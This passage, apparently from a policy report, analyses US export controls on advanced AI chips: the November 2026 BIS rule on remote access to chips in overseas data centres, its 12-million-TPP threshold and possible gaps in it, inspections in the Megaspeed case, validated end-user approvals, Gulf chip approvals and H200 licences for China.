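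Tan reports that Malaysian officials have visited the data centres that SpeedMatrix uses, but that the trade ministry insists the visits were routine and cleared nobody. An operator that expects a visit could also hide missing chips by borrowing servers for the day or leaving empty cases in the racks. Inspectors can guard against this by arriving at short notice and reading the serial numbers from the chips themselves.

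They do not need to read every one. If a share *d* of the servers is missing and inspectors look for *n* servers chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If a tenth of the servers are missing, checking 30 at random gives a 96% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. If only 1% are missing, it takes about 300 checks to reach 95%. A small sample is therefore good at detecting large-scale diversion but can easily miss a smaller one, even though 1% of the servers would be worth about $46 million, based on Bloomberg's $4.6 billion estimate.

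The inspectors must choose servers from the suppliers' sales lists and then ask to see them. If they choose from the racks instead, they cannot discover that any are missing. This is one reason Singapore's difficulty in getting information about Supermicro matters. A missing server does not prove smuggling, since the owner may have sold it lawfully or sent it for repair, but the owner must produce the paperwork.

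Inspectors can easily check the chip count against the landlord's electricity meter. At Parshall's figure of about 1 kilowatt for a working H100, 8,000 of them should draw about 8 megawatts, excluding cooling. A tenant that draws 5 megawatts may have moved 3,000 chips or may lack customers. Low power use doesn't show which is true, but it is a reason to inspect the site.

#### What Megaspeed's count could settle

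A full count of the chips, matched against the suppliers' lists, would be strong evidence of whether any were physically diverted. Megaspeed is paying the law firm that leads the count, so the evidence would be stronger if investigators could repeat part of it. The count would also come more than a year after Nvidia's last sales, so it might not show that chips had left and come back unless the firm compared the results with shipping, repair and usage records from the whole period.

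Investigators could not tell from the count who had used the chips. They would need SpeedMatrix's customer contracts and access logs from 2024 onwards, then the same records from any customer that sublet its machines. If SpeedMatrix has deleted its logs, investigators may have to reconstruct the list of users from payments.

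## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

US export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, though the rental itself still does not count as an export.

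### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

Export controls apply when a machine, a copy of a program or technical knowledge goes to another country. When a customer in Shanghai rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays where it is and only the customer's data and results travel. In January 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, which foreigners could use remotely as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

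Both opinions came before companies trained large language models. A customer that trains a model on a rented cluster can download the weights afterward, so renting the chips may serve it almost as well as owning them.

Chinese companies used this option on a large scale. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs through a data centre in Indonesia. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, and the United States does not allow its sale to China. The post also mentions a $1.2 billion Tencent deal. Alibaba's agreement with Megaspeed appears to have been another such rental.

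In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, in August, BIS's enforcement staff began a review, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). They drew up one list of countries whose black markets send chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list was an odd task for an enforcement office because remote use was legal.

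The Commerce Department had shelved several draft rules, including one that would have limited sales to Malaysia and Thailand. By the end of August it was drafting a new rule, according to a report in *The Information* relayed by Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026).

#### The guidance of May 31, 2026

A Chinese company could also set up a subsidiary abroad to buy the chips, but such sales already required a licence. Since November 17, 2023, the export rules had covered sales of advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the chips went somewhere else.

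In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration. This left many companies unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The doubt concerned Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). BIS confirmed in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, that the requirement had never lapsed.

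The guidance also said that "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define the phrase. An operator that had bought chips during the period of confusion could therefore keep running them, but did not know for how long. The guidance did not affect ordinary rentals. If a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent bought the chips and a Chinese company rented them, that arrangement alone did not require either company to get a licence.

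### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department power over remote access itself. An earlier bill stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. The House passed a revised version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026.

The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reproduces the bill and the debate. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would let BIS license remote access, as it can exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It would cover negligent access without lowering the standard of intent for criminal liability.

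The bill sets no threshold and names no countries, so BIS would have to decide both. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill's text covers any "foreign person", although one supporter, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the definition was limited to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

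Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsor the Senate version, S. 3519, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its own rule in November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How § 744.24 works

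BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before BIS invites comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires.

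The new section regulates the movement and use of the chips. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to or for a covered customer. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. That list includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.

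BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also does not withdraw the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position but leaves part of it in place.

US rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster explains that § 744.24 has no such exemption, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by building a controlled chip into a server made abroad.

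#### Knowledge and ownership

The duty depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. As in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a company cannot escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether people in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Nvidia, for example, could not safely sell to a new cloud company without asking whom that company planned to serve.

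The parent test would cover Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary in the Megaspeed case, because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A start-up founded by Chinese engineers could fall outside the test if it had moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no parent company elsewhere. The supplier would still have to look into who controlled the start-up, since a Singapore address might be a front.

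#### Chips already abroad

US export law treats a change in an item's use or user within the same foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. Section 744.24 uses this definition to cover chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Thailand serves only Thai customers at first and later rents a large cluster to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current owner was not involved in the original purchase.

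Data centres that were already providing significant compute to covered customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of new chips, which would worry a growing cloud company more than one with no room for more chips.

Morrison Foerster also says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. This matters to operators that relied on the older opinions, because applying for a licence means telling BIS what they have been doing.

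#### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos shown to each user of a shop or social network. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent a large cluster in Singapore to suggest clothes to its customers.

The same cluster could also train a language model. The exemption depends on what the customer runs, so an operator has to find out whether the cluster is running a recommender. Detecting training in the telemetry would not be enough to tell, because recommender systems need training too.

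### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the speed ratings of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to about 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's published speeds for its newer racks, each with 72 GPUs, give these results:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Amount that crosses the threshold |
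|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,800 | About 760 chips |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (Blackwell) | 2.9 million | The fifth rack |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (Blackwell Ultra) | 4.3 million | The third rack |

The GB300 rack scores higher mainly because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for inference. Its 16-bit speed is about the same as the GB200's, so a customer who needs 16-bit arithmetic can get less computing power from the newer rack before reaching the threshold.

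Dividing the threshold by the bit length gives the peak speed of a cluster of H100s at the limit:

12,000,000 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second

At the 34% utilisation used in earlier examples, 90 days of work comes to:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Even at full speed, the total would be about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The realistic figure is one-fiftieth of the 10^26-operation threshold in Executive Order 14110, and at that pace a customer would need more than 12 years to reach the threshold.

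A Chinese developer could still train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which was near the frontier at the end of 2024, on a rented cluster that needs no licence under § 744.24. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same computing speed. A cluster at the limit of 760 chips would take about five months to do this. It could not train a 2026 frontier model in a reasonable time.

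INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell GPUs would have been about seven or eight times the limit. For comparison, the never-enforced AI Diffusion Rule exempted small orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

#### Speed without time

Because TPP leaves out time, a short rental can cross the threshold while a much larger job stays below it. A Chinese customer who rents 10,000 H100s for a single day would be over the threshold, while one who rents 700 for a year would not. At 34% utilisation, the first would perform about 2.9 × 10^23 operations and the second about 7.4 × 10^24, some 25 times as many.

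A limit on speed is easier to apply because, before the job begins, the operator knows how many chips it has assigned and does not need to estimate utilisation. It also slows a customer's research, which involves many experiments as well as one final training run. But it does not stop a patient customer from running a smaller cluster indefinitely.

#### Adding up sites and customers

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot avoid the rule by putting 400 H100s for the same customer in each of two linked data centres.

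Unrelated operators probably do not form a unified whole if their only connection is a customer's own traffic. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten competing companies, about nine times the threshold in total, and train one model across them with the low-communication methods described earlier. Each company could truthfully say that it did not know the others were involved.

It is less clear how an operator should count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. If each customer counts separately, an operator could rent 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms without a licence. If they count together, two such customers would cross the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest, and expects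 the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for comments.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's second main part applies to physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

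This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. For example, a Malaysian cloud company that serves only Malaysian hospitals needs a licence for its chips. An American company or its subsidiary does not need one, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

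The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in these markets because they can add chips without waiting for a licence, but § 744.24 still applies to them. An American company that rented Alibaba 1,000 H100s in its Malaysian data centre would be subject to the same remote-access rule as a local competitor.

The rule's two parts match the two problems that the Megaspeed case raised: smuggled chips and undisclosed remote customers. Licensing every shipment may help prevent smuggling because it gives officials a chance to ask about the buyer and the site before the chips leave.

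### What an operator would have to show

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that overseas data centres serving companies in China and the other covered countries must identify their end users. An operator that wanted to prove it had stayed within the rule would need more than names:

| Question | Useful record | Main weakness |
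|---|---|---|
| Is the customer covered? | Company registers, ownership charts, beneficial owners | Shell companies and nominee owners |
| How much compute does it get? | Chips assigned to each account every day, with their TPP | Cannot reveal subletting |
| Who else uses the machines? | Resellers' customer lists, and a contractual right to check them | Depends on the resellers' honesty |
| Are the sites linked? | Network plans and records of traffic between sites | The definition leaves room for dispute |
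| Is it a recommender system? | The customer's declaration, compared with telemetry | The hardware can run other models too |
| Did the service begin before the rule? | Old contracts and usage logs | The operator may have deleted them |

The operator already has the second record, because it bills by the chip and the hour. TPP comes from the manufacturer's specifications, so no one has to measure the customer's workload. In this respect, § 744.24 is easier to follow than a reporting rule based on FLOP, and an operator could apply it even to a bare-metal server it cannot inspect.

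Resale is the hardest part. An operator with 4,000 H100s might rent 500 of them to a Chinese company's local subsidiary and 300 to a reseller in Singapore. The subsidiary's chips total 7.9 million TPP. If the reseller has sublet all its chips to the same Chinese company, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, but it could not tell this from its own usage logs. The rule covers indirect access, but an operator that asked reasonable questions and received false answers might not have had the "knowledge" that creates the duty.

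The knowledge standard therefore gives operators a reason to ask some questions, but they may still not learn the truth. A prudent operator would require resellers to identify their customers, forbid further subletting without permission, and reserve the right to inspect the resellers' records. US export rules ordinarily require companies to keep records for five years, compared with two years in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers.

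BIS already requires similar information under its January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must list remote end users from eight countries, including China, and the recipient must have customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could attach comparable conditions to licences under § 744.24, which would give it a customer list to compare with the operator's logs.

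### Chips inside the United States and access through APIs

The rule appears not to restrict a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, although the phrase "wherever located" in its background section could suggest that US data centres are covered. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the duty applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is none of these, and neither is a change of customer there.

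| What the Chinese company does | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Has a subsidiary in Malaysia buy advanced chips | Licence required | Licence required |
| Rents chips in Malaysia from a company with no Chinese parent | Generally no licence | Licence required above 12 million TPP |
| Rents chips in the United States | Generally no licence | Apparently unchanged |
| Pays for answers from a model that another company runs | Generally no licence | Unclear for very heavy use |

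The domestic gap may seem strange, since the rule is meant to limit what Chinese companies can do with American chips. One possible justification is that American authorities can reach a data centre in Texas much more easily than one abroad, since they can subpoena the operator and order it to stop. But no law in force requires the operator to check whether an ordinary customer has a Chinese parent company. The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have helped fill this gap, and so would the Remote Access Security Act, which could cover a chip in any country if its user was a foreign person in a different one.

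Access through an application programming interface (API) is harder to classify. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that someone else runs. The customer receives answers but cannot use the chips to train its own model. On an ordinary reading, the customer is buying a service rather than access to computing power.

BIS's wording could also support the opposite view. The control covers compute provided "to or for" a company, directly or indirectly, and BIS wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. If an operator set aside 1,000 H100s to answer one Chinese company's requests, an official could argue that the operator was providing that compute for the company. Most API providers process many customers' requests on the same chips. If Chinese companies sent 5% of the requests to a service that used 20,000 H100s, their share would also be about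 1,000 chips, but no chips would be reserved for them. BIS would have to decide how to count shared chips before it could apply the threshold to such a service.

If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia and sells its own API from there, the operator has to count the machines because the developer controls them. This applies even if all the developer's users are in Malaysia.

### Enforcement outside the United States

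Advanced Nvidia chips are generally made in Taiwan, but US rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on certain American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule still applies this provision worldwide for advanced computing. The US government therefore claims authority over a chip as it passes from Taiwan to a server maker, a buyer in Malaysia and any later owner.

Even with US legal authority, American agents need the operator's consent or the host government's help to enter a Malaysian data centre or take its logs, as they did when they checked Megaspeed in Singapore. Without either, BIS can refuse licences, put the operator on the Entity List, or press American suppliers for their records. As with Megaspeed's listing, none of these measures switches off the chips an operator already has.

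BIS will also monitor countries that "tolerate evasion", which could face penalties such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. A country might inspect its data centres to avoid these penalties, but its officials could also become reluctant to share evidence of evasion.

#### A possible legal challenge

An operator might argue in court that BIS has no power to control rentals. Stanciuc raised this doubt in August, noting that BIS built its powers around the movement of physical goods. Licensing the original sale of a chip is well within those powers, and BIS has long attached conditions to the use of what it licenses. The operator's argument is more plausible when the chips are already abroad and the only change is a new remote customer.

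BIS could answer that the 2018 Act explicitly covers changes of end use and end user. A challenger could reply that BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. The challenger could also quote supporters of the Remote Access Security Act. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access", and the Democrat Gabe Amo said that current laws do not explicitly cover it. These remarks do not settle what the 2018 Act means, but they would be awkward for the government. Passing the bill would remove most of the uncertainty.

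### Reactions up to December 2026

The rule appeared on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over the Megaspeed affair. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

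BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This may matter later because BIS will have to interpret the threshold, process the applications and defend a text it did not write.

In the press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls the rule "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI and describes America as "serious about closing" such loopholes. The headline's stronger claim, that the rule closes the loophole, goes too far because the rule leaves room for rentals below the threshold and inside the United States.

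*Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to circumvent other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details with American officials. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that it was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The phrase suggests an arrangement in which reliable buyers could get chips more easily, though the existing exemption covers only American companies.

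Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the US crackdown could "snuff out" South-East Asia's data-centre boom. Local operators may lose Chinese customers and have to wait for licences to serve everyone else. How much they lose will depend largely on how quickly BIS handles applications and how many it approves.

The Carnegie Endowment reported that industry groups had already opposed the Remote Access Security Act. Stanciuc predicted in August that Nvidia and its peers would fight any limit on overseas data centres. Lawyers who advise these companies have been more measured. Morrison Foerster told clients that some of the changes were unexpected and would have major implications, and urged them to review their contracts and customer checks promptly. Companies can submit comments until January 19, 2027, about four weeks before existing operators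 need their licences.

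## Approved data centres: validated end users, the Gulf campuses and the H200 licences

The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to find out whom a data centre serves. American officials have also tried a more direct approach, vetting a facility or its owner before letting it receive chips on stated conditions. They have done this through a general programme for approved data centres, individual approvals for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and a licensing policy for sales to China. Some of the conditions are much easier to check than others, although they look similar on paper.

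### The validated end-user programme

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company that US officials have vetted so that exporters can ship it certain goods without applying for a licence each time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened this long-standing programme to data centres from October 2, 2024. Data centres in China and the other Country Group D:5 countries could not apply. Each approval named the company, its address and the items it could receive. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explains that a shipment had to match those details to go without a licence.

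The approval was tied to an address and did not cover servers delivered to another building, which gave officials a simple test. However, an approved company could move equipment between its own approved sites, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. An inspector counting the chips would therefore have needed the company's transfer records as well as the suppliers' invoices.

The End-User Review Committee decides who joins or leaves the list. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee considers the level of the technology and the applicant's customers and compliance plans, among other factors. End users can lose their status without breaching the rules. In August 2025 the US government withdrew VEU status from the chip factories that Samsung and SK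 Hynix run in China, as a change of policy.

#### What an applicant had to show

Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, reported that applicants might have to give officials detailed information about their customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures. The host government would also have to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added more specific security requirements. The table combines these with the programme's general rules on records and visits.

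| Subject | What officials wanted | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Details of who uses the data centre | Forbidden users, if the applicant knows and names them |
| Ownership | Evidence of who owns and controls the company | A parent company in an arms-embargoed country |
| Chips and data | Compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's cloud security standard | Weak protection against theft and intrusion |
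| AI systems | Cybersecurity measures specific to AI | Poor protection of model weights |
| Suppliers and staff | Supply-chain and personnel security | Risky equipment or employees |
| Host country | Assurances from its government, where required | Whether officials there would cooperate |
| Records and visits | Records of shipments, periodic reports and access for reviews | Equipment missing from the approved site |

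Most of these demands concern site security. A data centre with excellent locks, guards and firewalls can still rent its machines to a company that hides its real owner. Customer checks are the only demand aimed directly at that problem, and they have the weaknesses already described for cloud companies in general.

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have made this programme part of a worldwide system. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, subject to exceptions. The US government would have judged each application by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had accepted. The bureau acknowledged that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when a vetted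 company operated in an allied country with strong export controls.

The rule created two kinds of data-centre approval. Companies from the United States and a short list of close allies could seek a universal approval, while companies from almost anywhere else could seek a national one. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country could get neither.

Approval also mattered because the rule limited how much computing power, measured in TPP, most countries could import. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sold to a company under an ordinary licence would have counted against the host country's allocation. If the company then won national approval, it would have received its own allocation, and its later purchases would no longer have counted against the country's.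 Host governments therefore had a reason to want local companies to meet the American conditions.

The owner of the chips had to apply, even if another company owned the building or controlled the network. An applicant that could not vouch for everything itself had to name the other companies involved, and officials could ask those companies for written assurances. Under these rules, Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix, which installed its own servers in rented space in Malaysia, would have been the applicant, and its landlords might have had to vouch for the physical security. But neither SpeedMatrix nor its landlords would necessarily have known about a customer's subtenants.

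#### What survived the rescission

The Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. They had until January 15, 2026 to comply with three paragraphs that JD Supra (2025) describes as the baseline security obligations for validated end users. The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so these three paragraphs never became binding in practice.

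The announcement did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, in November 2025 whether the press release counted as a rule. If it did, the department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) described the rule in mid-2026 as unenforced but still in the regulations. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the remote-access licence.

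| Part of the 2025 system | Position after November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips to every country | Gone; earlier requirements for listed groups of countries are back, and five more countries need licences |
| National allocations of computing power | Gone |
| Export control on model weights | Gone |
| Universal and national data-centre approvals | Gone |
| Licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing | Kept |
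| Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology | Kept |
| Data-centre approvals under the original October 2024 rule | Unclear |

Morrison Foerster confirms the two parts that remain and says that the new rule removes "most" of the old one. Whether the 2024 programme survives is less clear. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, writes that BIS removed the data-centre VEU framework from the regulations, but elsewhere mentions only the framework's caps. The Diffusion Rule had amended an existing programme, so undoing only the 2025 amendments would restore the October 2024 text, while deleting the whole framework would end both versions. A data-centre company seeking standing approval would have to check the current wording of section 748.15 before relying on either account.

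### The Gulf approvals

Since 2023, BIS has required licences for advanced chips sent to a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Officials in the two Gulf states and Washington have largely negotiated access company by company. American officials were concerned that chips or models might reach China. G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, had earlier had close business ties with China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the group told American officials that it would remove Chinese equipment and cut those ties.

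In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee, but its announcement did not list them. If each GPU counts as one chip, 35,000 of them fill about 490 of the 72-GPU racks described earlier. At about 4.3 million TPP a rack, each company's total is:

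35,000 ÷ 72 × 4.3 million ≈ 2.1 billion TPP

This is about 174 times the computing power that a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Even a small share of either company's capacity would therefore be significant, so the conditions on customers deserve as much attention as the number of machines.

#### Microsoft's licences

Microsoft obtained its own licences for data centres in the Emirates. It announced in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of GB300s, in September 2025.

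These numbers look larger than G42's only because the A100 is a much older chip, with a TPP of about 5,000. The September licences come to about 300 million TPP, or some 70 racks of GB300s, which is about a seventh of G42's approval.

US authorities also have less direct legal power over G42 than over Microsoft. Microsoft is an American company, so they can demand its records and punish it at home, and it would risk its other licences by breaking the conditions. G42 has strong reasons to cooperate because it depends on American chips and partners, but US officials need its consent or help from the Emirati government to enter its buildings or take its logs.

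#### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs controlled American technology in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it presents as a compliance framework that meets US requirements. The framework is meant to keep the chips in a separate part of the business with its own rules for customers, staff and equipment, so that G42 can show compliance there without applying those rules to the whole company.

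A separate environment could make several kinds of cheating harder, because its operator can compare the equipment with an approved inventory, limit who may administer the servers and record which account uses which machines. To show that no forbidden customer had used the chips, those records would also have to cover resale, so G42 would need a customer list from any cloud company that rents machines from it.

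It also matters who reads the logs, because G42 operates the environment and so records its own conduct. BIS could check the logs if it received them in full and could compare them with deliveries, power use and customer contracts. A periodic summary would be much weaker evidence, since an operator could leave out an inconvenient customer. Microsoft or another American partner might be able to check the records, but only for the machines it runs.

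#### Release in stages

The approvals cover a fraction of what the Gulf companies want. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth of them for G42. The 35,000 chips approved that November were about a third of G42's annual share under that plan. Also in May 2025, G42, OpenAI and other companies announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. They expected its first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026.

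Building in stages gives American officials their best means of enforcement. They cannot easily recover chips after delivery, but they can refuse the next batch if the records from the first contain discrepancies. This threat is effective while the buyer still wants many more chips. It is less effective near the end of a project, or if the US government has other reasons to keep approving shipments, such as a promise of investment in American data centres.

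Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country and that the September licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The authorisations for G42 and Humain were also permissions, and the 200 megawatts were planned capacity, so neither shows how many chips were delivered.

### Licences for H200-class chips in China

The US government has made some sales to China easier, in contrast to the remote-access rule. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers there, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on January 15 and replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with a review of each application.

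The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. Blackwell chips exceed the limits.

Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, officials still start from a presumption of denial. This seems an odd way to prevent misuse, because American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian site more easily. Requiring chips to be exported from the United States does bring those made in Taiwan through American territory, where a laboratory can test them and the government can collect its share as a tariff.

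#### The conditions and their evidence

An exporter has to support its application with certifications on nine subjects. None concerns the safety of the models that customers will train. The main conditions call for very different kinds of evidence:

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is no faster than declared | An independent US laboratory | Repeat the test |
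| Sales will not delay American orders | Exporter | Order books and delivery dates |
| Exports stay within the volume cap | Exporter | Sales and customs records |
| No military or weapons use | Exporter, relying on the buyer | Visits and intelligence |
| The buyer screens its remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | Read the procedures, then compare them with customer files |
| The list of remote users is complete | Buyer, through the exporter | Access logs and resellers' records |
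| Model weights stay with disclosed users | Buyer, through the exporter | Very difficult, because weights can be copied |
| The site is physically secure | Buyer, through the exporter | Visit the site |

The upper rows depend mostly on records and goods in the United States, while the lower rows depend on what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

The laboratory test is the most clearly defined of these checks. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It tests a representative sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and an exporter that used it then loses the more favourable review until it finds another. The test can prevent an exporter from sending a more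 powerful chip than the licence allows, but it doesn't show what happens to the chips after delivery.

Customer checks must keep out military users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List. The buyer describes its procedures to the exporter, which passes the description to BIS. The exporter also lists the intended remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China or seven other jurisdictions. The list is a useful start because officials can check it for forbidden names before any chips leave. But it covers only intended users, and the January rule sets no schedule for updating it, though BIS could add one to an individual licence.

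#### A condition on model weights

If the buyer rents the chips to others, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers must also not give forbidden parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

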